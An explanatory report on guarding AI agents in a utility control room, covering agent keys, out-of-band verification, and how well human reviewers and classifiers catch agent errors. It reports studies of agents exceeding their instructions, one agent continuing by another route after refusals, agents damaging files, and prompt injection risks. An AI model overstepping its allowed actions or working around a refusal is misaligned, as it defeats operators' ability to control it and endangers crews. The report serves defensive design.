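The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can replace algorithms as threats change. A utility can best require this capability when it buys equipment, because adding it later may mean replacing the device. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't fix immediately. A utility could do the same for old field controllers, starting with those that serve hospitals or could energise a line under repair.

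### Which protections should depend on the action

Every agent, even one that only summarises alarms, should have its own key, a registry entry and an authenticated connection, and staff must be able to revoke the key quickly. Without these protections, attackers could use a low-risk agent to pass false information to a more powerful one. Most of the cost comes at installation. For every action, the utility should also treat outside text as untrusted and never accept a voice alone as proof of identity.

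Other checks add a burden each time they are used, or stop legitimate work when they fail. If an extra check wrongly rejected one command in 1,000, it would block about ten voltage adjustments (B) a year but only one feeder switching operation (C) in 20 years. Strict checks are therefore more practical for C, where they also prevent more harm. But the failures could cluster in a storm, when C is most urgent, so the control room needs a tested way to do the switching without the agent.

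For the invented utility, the protections might increase like this:

| | A: alarm summary | B: voltage setpoint | C: feeder switching | D: relay settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's key is | Protected software storage | Security chip | Security chip | Security chip; the key can't open a relay |
| What gets a signature | The summary, with its sources | Every command | Every command, tied to the approved job | The final file, signed by two engineers |
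| Attestation | At start-up and after updates | Daily | Before each job | Before each draft |
| Text the agent may read | Alarms and field reports | None, only measurements | Fixed fields from the work order | Approved engineering studies |
| Who can register a new key | One administrator | One administrator, with a later review | Two people | Two people |
| Request from a person | Normal login | Normal login for a change within the band | FIDO2 login and a second-channel check | FIDO2 login and a second-channel check |

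B needs no free text, so the utility can block it and close the main route for prompt injection. In D, the agent has no access to the relays, so the engineers who load the settings are the more attractive target. Their logins, and the help desk that can reset them, need the strongest protection.

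## When does out-of-band verification work?

A utility's login system can work as designed and still admit an impostor, for instance if the help desk has registered the impostor's key. Out-of-band verification gives staff another chance to catch the impostor. Before acting on a request, they confirm it through a channel independent of the one it arrived on, so an attacker has to control both. How hard that is depends on what the channels share.

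### What counts as independent

Two channels are independent if an attacker or fault that controls the first cannot use that control to answer, alter or block the second. The second channel must therefore not rely on any device, account, network, directory or person that may already be compromised. Staff can test this by supposing, for example, that an attacker took over the shift supervisor's laptop, email account and office network before the request arrived, and asking whether the attacker could also answer the check.

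*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three kinds of out-of-band channel: direct access to a machine without going through a network, a network path physically separate from the one that carries daily traffic, and non-electronic routes such as the post.

Independence also depends on the threat. NIST notes that a backup computer site's distance from the primary site protects against disasters such as floods but matters less against hostile attacks. Similarly, a telephone exchange in another city would survive a local flood, but not an attacker with the password of the administrator who runs both sites.

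Even if only some attackers control both channels, their share can set the limit on how well a check works. Suppose one in ten attackers who break into the office network also gains control of its phones. Phoning to confirm a request will fail against at least one in ten of these attackers, even if staff always dial the right number.

### Checks that only look independent

The simplest mistake is to call back on a number the caller supplied, because the attacker will answer. The attackers in the Fideuram fraud also supplied the confirmation. *Deepfake Defense* (2025), by IOActive, a security company that has used cloned voices to test an organisation's staff, recommends hanging up and calling the number in the company directory. Caller ID is no substitute for this, because phone companies can now verify the number behind some calls but not who is speaking.

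Calling the right number can also fail if the phone system runs on the compromised network. Many office phones share a network with email, and an attacker who controls that network may be able to redirect the supervisor's extension. The directory may be on the same network, in which case the attacker could change the supervisor's listed number. Calling a mobile number from a printed list avoids both problems.

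NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) cover logins to US government systems. According to NIST's *Change Log*, they no longer ban the use of internet phone numbers for out-of-band checks. A utility could therefore follow the guidelines and still route its callbacks through the network it is worried about.

An approval prompt on the same workstation is weaker still, since malicious software that forges a command can also click "approve". NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the login guidelines, lets both channels end on one device as long as the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation. An attacker who controls the device can cause such a leak. The NIST catalogue has a stricter option, in which one part of the login comes from a separate device, and for feeder switching (C) this is worth the cost of a phone.

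A second AI can also fail as a check if it relies on the same false data as the first. Suppose the agent proposes moving customers to a feeder that appears to have 120 amps to spare, but an attacker has falsified the load reading. A second AI from another vendor reads the same value and agrees. NIST recommends diverse technology to prevent one flaw from disabling many components, though it warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. Using a different model protects against a flaw in the first model, but neither model can detect a false reading without other data to compare it with.

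Adding more checkers and taking a vote doesn't necessarily help. If two of three checkers read the falsified meter, the false value wins.

Two channels can depend on the same person, which is easy to overlook because network diagrams don't show people. If one help-desk employee can reset the supervisor's login and change the supervisor's phone number on file, anyone who deceives that employee can control both channels. The utility could give those two jobs to different people, or require a second person to approve either change.

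### Who is asking, for what, and are the facts right?

A second channel can confirm who is asking, exactly what they are asking for, and whether the physical facts are as claimed. A method that confirms one of these well may not confirm the others at all.

Grid control rooms already have a careful routine for confirming what someone is asking for. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, the standard COM-002-4, sets out what the industry calls three-part communication:

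1. One person gives the instruction.
2. The receiver repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
3. The first person confirms that the repetition was right, or gives the instruction again.

If the receiver doesn't reply or doesn't understand, the person giving the instruction has to take some other action. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard in 2015, in *Communications Reliability Standards*. The standard covers instructions that affect the bulk electric system. This excludes most switching on city feeders, but a local utility can use the same routine.

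NERC's *Consideration of Comments* records that many companies doubted the need for three-part communication in routine operations. In comments that NERC (2013) collected on a later draft of the standard, one respondent objected that repeating an instruction could worsen a fragile situation on the grid.

The final standard is strictest in emergencies. For ordinary instructions, companies that run the grid must write a protocol, train their staff and assess at least once a year how well staff follow it. In an emergency, a single failure to use the routine is a violation. This seems right, because a misheard switch number could do far more harm than the few seconds' delay from repeating an order.

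The standard does not require the receiver to check who is speaking. An impostor with a cloned voice could order the control room to open switch 14, hear the order repeated and say "correct". Repeating the order would then only make sure that the control room opened the switch the impostor intended. With little effort, the receiver can call back on a number from the directory and repeat the order on that call, which checks both the speaker's identity and the content of the order.

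Neither check would reveal that a genuine order rests on a mistake. Butler's *The Agent Has Been Verified. Now Prove the Execution* describes an AI agent with valid credentials that decides to reduce the fresh air entering a large building. More people may have arrived, or a damper may have failed, since the agent made its calculation. Building equipment already has some protection against commands that don't suit current conditions. A fan that receives a start command won't run unless its safety devices and damper positions allow it, whoever sent the command.

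Butler adds that a reading can be too old after 30 seconds, and that more dangerous actions should have stricter age limits. The article is an opinion piece and reports no tests, but power grids have the same problem. A five-minute-old load reading may be fine for an alarm summary (A) but useless for switching at the evening peak.

An independent sensor check needs a separate instrument with its own route to the control room. Two screens showing the same SCADA value provide only one reading, and attackers have falsified data on operators' screens.

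Operators can use physical laws to check instruments against each other. If a feeder splits into two branches and has no solar panels or other generators on it, the current leaving the substation should roughly equal the sum of the currents in the branches. If the substation meter shows 200 amps while the branch meters show 150 and 130, at least one reading must be wrong. Operators can't tell from this comparison which meter is faulty, but they have a reason to delay the switching. An attacker would have to falsify several meters consistently to avoid detection.

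Only a person on site can check some facts. A load meter cannot show that a crew member is still on the line or that a switch has jammed half open. After switching, staff should also check the result, because the equipment may not have done what the command specified.

### NIST's rules for codes and logins

NIST's login guidelines define an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device, usually a phone, that the user controls and the system can contact over a separate channel. The system generates a random code of at least six digits, and the user must transfer it from one channel to the other, for example by typing a code from the phone into the login page. The user must finish within ten minutes, and each code works only once. The system must disable the device after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts, so someone guessing at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

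NIST no longer accepts an older method in which the phone displayed a number and asked the user to approve the login if it matched the number on the computer. Many people could approve without comparing the numbers, and some attackers sent repeated prompts until an annoyed user gave in. NIST therefore requires users to transfer the code between devices.

NIST does not accept email for out-of-band codes, and it restricts ordinary phone calls and text messages. Systems should check for warning signs, such as a recently replaced SIM card, before they send a code by phone. Changing a user's registered number counts as registering a new device. NIST also bans voice recognition as proof of identity.

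An attacker can still phish a code that meets all these rules by building a copy of the login page. The user types the code into the copy, and the attacker enters it on the real page before it expires. For this reason, NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* accepts out-of-band codes only at the lower two of its three levels.

| Level | Confidence that the user controls the registered device or secret | What the user needs | Out-of-band code accepted? | Log in again after |
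|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | One factor, such as a password | Yes, by itself | 30 days |
| 2 | High | Two different factors | Yes, with a second factor | 24 hours, or one hour without activity |
| 3 | Very high | A secret key that cannot leave its hardware, plus a PIN, password or biometric check | No | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

A FIDO2 login can meet level 3 if the key stays in its hardware. The time limits suit a control room less well, because an operator may suddenly have to act after watching a quiet screen for 15 minutes. IEC 62443-3-3, an international security standard for industrial control systems, requires that authentication not hinder emergency actions. A utility could keep the operator's workstation logged in inside a locked and staffed room, and require a fresh login only for dangerous commands.

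A second channel can still be necessary after a level 3 login, because the levels in the table rate how well someone has logged in, and malicious software can change the command after a genuine login. The NIST catalogue describes a second channel that covers this case. A user logs in from a laptop and requests an action, and the server then contacts the user's mobile phone to check that the request is genuine. NIST suggests using this when there is suspicious activity, when the threat level rises, or when the requested action could do serious harm. For C, the phone can be used to confirm the requested action after the login has established who is requesting it.

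### From a phone call to a key switch

The methods below run roughly from weak to strong. The delays and hours are invented estimates for the utility's 50 feeder-switching jobs a year.

| Method | What it can confirm | How it can fail | Delay per job | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to a number on file | Who is asking; also what, if the receiver repeats the order | Someone has redirected the phone or changed the directory | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
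| Approval on a separate managed device | Who is approving and exactly what | The approver taps "yes" by habit | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Dual approval | The same, plus a second judgement | Both people rely on the same false data | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Physical presence or a key switch | The facts on site, and that someone is there to act | The person makes a mistake, or leaves the key in | 1 hour | 100 hours for a two-person crew |

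The order is only a guide, because the methods confirm different things. Two approvals from people in the control room are weaker evidence that a line is clear than one report from a crew member standing beside it.

Device approval is fast and cheap once the utility has bought and set up the phones, but its usefulness depends heavily on what the screen shows. An approver learns almost nothing from "Approve job 308?" and needs a prompt such as "Close switch 14, then open switch 22; moves 900 customers to feeder 6". The switching system should produce this text, since an agent that wrote its own prompts could show one command and send another. The phone can then sign the exact command, and the switching system can reject anything that differs from it. The phone should use the mobile network, not the office Wi-Fi.

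Dual approval has a long history in security rules. In the NIST catalogue, clause AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve the commands an organisation lists. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. For changes to important systems, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* also requires both people to have the skill to tell whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved. That suits relay settings (D), where a second signature from someone who can't read the engineering study would be worth little.

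IEC 62443-3-3 calls for dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, but only at the highest of its four security levels. These levels describe what a control system can do, so a utility could buy a level 4 system and never turn on dual approval.

The rules on urgent actions have also changed. Under an older wording of the NIST clause, reproduced in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, organisations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under the current wording, they should consider the risk of using it in such cases. This gives a utility more discretion, but someone has to decide before an emergency whether dual authorization will apply.

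IOActive recommends choosing the two approvers from different parts of the company. For switching, it would also help if they checked different things. One could compare the feeder loads while the other phones the crew leader. If both looked at the same screen, the second approval would add little protection against false data.

Physical controls are the slowest to use but the hardest to defeat from a distance. Many industrial controllers have a key switch with positions such as "run" and "program". In the "run" position, they block new programs sent over the network. This protection lasts only while the switch is set to "run". In 2017, attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant where staff had left the key switches set to "program".

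Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* describes requiring two people with separate cards, keys or PINs to be present to open a highly sensitive area. A utility could apply this rule to a relay cabinet, where it would stop one person with a stolen key but would not prevent two honest engineers from loading the wrong file.

### Matching the methods to the four actions

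For the invented utility, a reasonable match would be:

| | A: alarm summary | B: voltage setpoint | C: feeder switching | D: relay settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Normal login | The agent's signature | FIDO2 login, plus a callback if the request came by phone | FIDO2 login for both engineers |
| Exactly what | No second channel | Software checks the limits | Approval on a separate phone that shows the full command | Both engineers compare the final file with the study |
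| Whether the facts are right | The original alarms stay on a separate display | Customers' meters confirm the voltage | Second load reading; crew leader confirms the line is clear; lock removed on site | Independent calculation, then a check of the settings on the relay |
| Added delay | None | None | About 5 minutes for a planned job, plus any travel | About a day |

Confirming every B adjustment by phone would take about 1,000 hours of staff time a year, assuming 10,000 adjustments and three minutes each for two people. That makes no sense when the expected harm is $1 per adjustment. A request to widen the 118-to-124-volt band would affect every later adjustment, so it should get a callback and approval from two engineers, even though the agent's daily work within the band needs neither.

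C needs different checks at different steps. The main check for moving customers between two healthy feeders is an independent load reading. Before energising a repaired line, the control room should also hear from the crew leader and have someone remove the physical lock. These extra steps may add only a few minutes if the crew leader is already on site.

A delay can help with D. IOActive suggests holding risky payments for 2 to 24 hours and asking for confirmation again during that time. A utility could do the same with a planned relay change. The hold gives the second engineer time to work out the setting independently and the supposed requester time to notice a request they never made. The utility would need a faster route for correcting a setting that is already dangerous.

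### When the second channel fails

Storms and attacks can remove the second channel just when the control room needs it. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, a set of rules from a utility in Washington state, makes radio the main channel for switching and allows the telephone only when radio isn't working at the job site. The telephone therefore replaces the radio rather than serving as a second channel for checking radio orders. If the radio fails and an order arrives by telephone, independent confirmation would take a third channel.

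Mobile phones may not provide an out-of-band channel for long in a blackout, since masts need electricity and their backup batteries run down. Attackers can also block calls, as they did during the 2015 attack in Ukraine, when they flooded a power company's call centre so that customers could not report the outage. A utility should therefore find out which channels would survive the loss of mains power, the office network and the mobile network, and practise using them.

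Printed lists of codes are a useful fallback. The login guidelines accept them if each code has at least six digits and works only once. A crew leader could read the next code over the radio, and the control room could check it against its own list. An eavesdropper could not reuse the code. IOActive advises against fixed passphrases because they can leak, and anyone listening to the radio would learn one the first time a crew used it. The printed lists also need protection, because a thief with a list and a radio could pose as the crew.

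An attacker might cut off the stronger channel, or claim that it has failed, to push staff towards a weaker one. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) advises caution when someone uses urgency to demand immediate action. A failed radio followed by an unusual and urgent phone order should make the control room more suspicious, though in a storm the order may be genuine. The utility needs to decide in advance what it will do by default if no independent channel works.

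Confirmations can also become so routine that people stop reading them. If every voltage adjustment needed approval, the approver's phone would buzz about 27 times a day, and the weekly prompt for feeder switching would look much like the rest. Limiting prompts to C and D makes each one stand out. For C, the system could also require the approver to type the switch numbers from the original job sheet, which is harder to do without looking than tapping "yes".

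Contact lists can go out of date without anyone noticing. If 15% of the people on a list change their job or number each year, about 15% of entries would be wrong just before an annual update, compared with about 1% before a monthly one. A wrong number delays the callback and can also defeat its purpose, because an operator under pressure may ask the caller for the right one. The operator should instead call someone else on the list who has the authority to confirm the order. Any new number should go on the list only after a check as strict as the one for registering a new login key.

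## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

A second channel can confirm that the shift supervisor sent a request, but someone still has to notice if the request is a mistake. How often people notice varies widely between experiments. In one, people supervising an AI assistant blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond its instructions. In another, software testers blocked fewer than 14% of clearly dangerous commands. Neither experiment took place in a control room, so a utility has to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. The research is most useful for showing what makes reviewers better or worse.

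### Lessons from older automation

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A control-room operator who watches an AI system and steps in only when something goes wrong has a similar job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this arrangement, known as keeping a human on the loop, as efficient but reliant on vigilance, which fades.

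Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads to commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't alert them. Alarm summaries (A) can lead to omission errors because an operator may not look for an alarm that the agent left out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

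Language models may make reviewers more likely to miss errors. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation discourages people from working out another explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Automation can also erode the skills that reviewers need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, with less practice at handling them. Suppose the invented utility's ten control-room operators share its 50 feeder-switching jobs (C) a year, so each plans about five. If the agent took over all the planning, the operators would soon be judging plans of a kind they no longer wrote. If they kept one job in five, each would still plan only one a year, so they would also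 need simulator practice.

Alarm overload is the best-known problem of this kind in control rooms, and process industries such as oil refining have limits for it. The suggested average in the American standard ISA-18.2 is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and the most an operator can manage over long periods is given as two. More than ten in ten minutes is classed as a flood. Kroposki's figure of 1,000 an hour is about 167 in ten minutes. Approval requests also take up operators' attention, so a utility should count them together with alarms. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that alerts from AI systems can also overload operators.

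### What happens when the advice is wrong

The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

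Wrong advice from an AI can cause errors that people would not have made on their own. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants who saw it made errors about a third of the time, compared with 4% on the same images for those who worked without it.

AI advice can still help people overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. An AI system that is usually right can therefore improve overall results while making people worse at catching its mistakes, and a utility that measures only overall results would miss that harm.

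People are also slow to notice when a good system gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gave 48 physicians an AI assistant whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Half the physicians had made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias. That group was no better at noticing the decline (33% did, compared with 42% of the others).

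Control-room experiments have mostly tested whether AI support helps. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. One group had no special support, a second had alarms sorted by priority, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early and recommended steps.

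In the two easier scenarios, the AI group reacted faster and performed better than the group with on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, which included an alarm flood, the AI made no significant difference except that people acknowledged more alarms, although sorting the alarms did reduce errors. AI advice therefore helped least when the operators were busiest. The experiment compared kinds of support, so it doesn't measure how often operators would reject bad advice.

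An earlier control-room study, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), found that decision support improved performance and reduced mental workload, but that operators could lose track of the plant's state as they came to depend on the system's guidance. This is a serious drawback for an approval gate, which relies on the operator to know when the guidance doesn't fit the situation.

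### Approving an AI agent's requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action individually allowed, on average, 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Nearly all of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people might welcome. Excluding that action, the share was still 32%. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

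Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports worse results for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. To test whether reviewers catch dangerous requests, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and changed the text of one permission request per session to a clearly dangerous command.

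The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as they handle more requests, although Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything at first. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with automated checks. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a control-room operator would. The decline during the session may matter more to a utility than the low starting rate.

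*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often review worked.

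Users who rarely approve an agent's individual steps may still be watching its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may notice problems that they couldn't have seen in any single approval request.

### What a real review needs

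Srivastava counts a human reviewer as a safeguard only if the person has the information, time, competence, authority and independence to detect a failure and override it. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that having a button that lets a person take over from an AI system doesn't prove that anyone can use it effectively.

Reviewers need to see the exact action and some evidence that didn't come from the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A control-room operator could likewise study a switching plan for ten minutes without making the call that would reveal a crew working on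 the line.

A better display of the agent's work may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Reviewers sometimes can't detect a problem from the action on the screen alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that they may also need to know about earlier steps. For example, two requests to move customers to feeder 6 might each fit within its spare capacity but overload it together. The approval screen should therefore show the feeder's projected load after all pending jobs, calculated by software other than the agent.

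Competent reviewers know where a tool tends to fail. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic control in the UK, found that controllers work safely with imperfect tools because they recognise when the tools are unreliable and know how to work around the problem. They learn this from daily use and from colleagues. A new AI model can suddenly make that knowledge out of date, so operators need fresh practice after each major update.

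Reviewers also need to be able to reject an AI's recommendation without being punished. In *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who can't explain what an AI adviser is doing is obliged to turn it off. That rule works only if managers accept the lost output. If a utility judges its operators by how quickly they restore power and counts each refusal as a delay, they will learn to approve the AI's recommendations.

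A refusal must also hold when the agent tries another approach. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a reviewer has a 70% chance of catching a bad plan each time it appears, and the agent can submit three versions with the same flaw, the chance that at least one gets through is about 66%. A refusal should therefore block the whole job until a person reopens it.

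The hardest condition to meet is that reviewers see errors often enough to stay alert. If the agent produced one bad switching plan every four years, each of the utility's ten operators would see one about every 40 years. Most would retire without ever seeing a plan they should refuse. This problem gets worse as the agent becomes more reliable.

### When an approval gate becomes a formality

Reviewer capacity is simple arithmetic:

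**Requests per hour × minutes per review ≤ minutes available per hour**

Suppose the utility extends the agent's work from planned switching to restoring power after storms, and one control-room operator does nothing but review its plans. A proper review takes five minutes, including a second load reading and a call to the crew leader, so the operator can properly review at most 12 plans an hour.

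Delays become serious well before that limit because requests arrive unevenly. The table assumes that requests arrive at random and that every review takes exactly five minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait before a review starts | Time per request if the reviewer keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 7.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
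| 11 | 92% | About 28 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 24 | 200% | Keeps growing | 2.5 minutes |
| 60 | 500% | Keeps growing | 1 minute |

At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer has to either leave customers waiting without power or halve the time for each review, to two and a half minutes. If the call to the crew leader takes three minutes, it no longer fits. The review is then only a formality for the most dangerous error, energising a line that someone is repairing, even though every plan still records who approved it and when. If the reviewer instead checks 12 plans properly, catches 70% of the errors in those and approves the other 12 unchecked, the overall catch rate falls to 35%.

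A utility can use its records to see whether reviewers are skipping checks. If approvals take 20 seconds when the necessary checks take five minutes, reviewers are not completing the checks. When requests arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the software should slow the agent down or bring in another reviewer.

An AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A likely reason is that some systems are better than others at flagging their doubtful answers.

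### How to measure oversight

The most direct way to measure how well a reviewer catches errors is to plant known errors among ordinary requests. The planted errors must be harmless even if someone approves them. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the request changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. For feeder switching, a simulator is safer than the live system, where a confused operator might respond to a fake request by changing something real.

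The workload should match what operators really face, including alarms and phone calls. Suppose each of the ten operators takes part in three four-hour storm exercises with five requests an hour. Of the 600 plans, 30 contain an error, scattered so that some exercises have none and others have two or three. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Invented result | What the utility learns |
|---|---|---|
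| Detection | Operators refused 18 of 30 bad plans | The true rate is probably between 42% and 75% |
| False refusals | Operators refused 19 of 570 good plans | About 3% of sound jobs would face a needless delay |
| Time taken | 4 minutes for bad plans they caught, 1 minute for those they missed | Rushing may explain many of the misses |
| Quality of intervention | In 15 of the 18 cases, the operator then did the right thing | Only half of the bad plans ended safely |

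It is easy to forget to measure whether a reviewer's response prevents harm. For example, an operator might spot an overload but respond by cutting off power to a hospital. False refusals matter as well, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error.

The planted errors should include some that are visible on the approval screen and some that only an independent check would reveal. If operators catch nearly all the visible errors and none of the others, they need better evidence, and more training in reading the screen would not help. Asking operators how confident they felt can't replace this test, because people in Yan's experiment reported a strong sense of control under every approval method, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through.

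Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' recommendation to test people and AI systems together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly. The utility could run one exercise with an agent that slowly gets worse, since most of the 48 physicians failed to notice that kind of decline.

Planting errors regularly can also help keep operators alert, because they then see bad plans several times a year instead of once in a career. If planted errors are too common, though, the exercises will overstate how well operators catch errors in normal work.

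### Alternatives to approving every action

An operator can approve a whole switching job at once, which saves time and shows how the steps fit together. People may take plans more seriously than single steps. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. Conditions can change after approval, so software should compare each step with the approved plan and stop the job if, for example, the load on the receiving feeder has risen.

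Random audits, like those suggested earlier for voltage adjustments (B), miss every error outside the sample. If reviewers check 10% of actions and catch 60% of the errors in them, they catch 6% of all errors. That rate is acceptable for voltage adjustments, but for feeder switching or relay settings (D) it would leave most serious errors in place.

**Review by a second AI.** In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a lower catch rate for an earlier version, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The earlier version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

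The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A control room could have the same problem if an operator's request to "get feeder 6 back" were treated as authorising every switching step involved.

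Adding a human reviewer to an AI reviewer may help less than expected. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers blocked only six of those, or about 5%. They blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people and AI reviewers tend to miss the same commands. A human reviewer adds more by checking something the AI can't see, such as whether the crew has left.

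**Asking for approval less often.** In Turan's simulation, a tiring reviewer let fewer dangerous actions through when asked less often, which supports saving human approval for the actions that matter most. Yan's experiment shows the limits of this idea. An AI model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, to a group of 44 people. They made far fewer decisions than those who reviewed every action, but still allowed 46% of the actions that went beyond the task.

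These results are compatible. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue, so the group had little to gain from fewer requests. It also saw the same neutral descriptions of actions as everyone else. Reducing the number of gates gives reviewers time to check more carefully, but the utility still has to provide the evidence and procedure they need to do so.

### Safeguard or scapegoat?

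Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people must approve actions whose errors could cause major harm, including restoring and reconfiguring service. This covers much of the utility's feeder switching. Their main reason is that AI systems learn from past data and can fail unpredictably in a crisis unlike any in that data, while people can interpret a new situation and decide what matters most. They acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair human judgement in a crisis. Anthropic reported that its classifier beat human reviewers, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

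The opposing view is that an approval gate can protect the company more than the public. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while the AI system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

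Suppose the approval screen shows a line as clear because someone updated the wrong work record. The control-room operator has 40 seconds, sees nothing unusual and approves the request, and the line electrocutes a crew member. An investigation would find the operator's name on the approval, but the people who could have prevented the death were those who accepted a work record instead of a call to the crew leader, and those who allowed requests to arrive faster than anyone could check them.

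The experiments support the critics' account of how approval often works in practice, but they don't show that a utility should remove approval for grave actions, because a reviewer who catches even a small share of catastrophic errors is worth paying for. By the earlier estimate, reviewing C would cover its cost if the reviewer caught one error in 500. The utility should not, however, count on the reviewer for more than tests have shown. If operators stop half of the bad plans in exercises, the utility should assume that the other half will reach the equipment, even where the law requires human oversight, and rely on locks and limits to contain them.

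It is fair to hold an operator responsible for skipping the call if the operator had five minutes, the crew leader's number and a real right to refuse. If the utility didn't provide those things, the manager who designed the gate should be responsible for the result, and that manager's name should be on record before the agent starts work.

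## What should happen when there is no time or nobody to ask?

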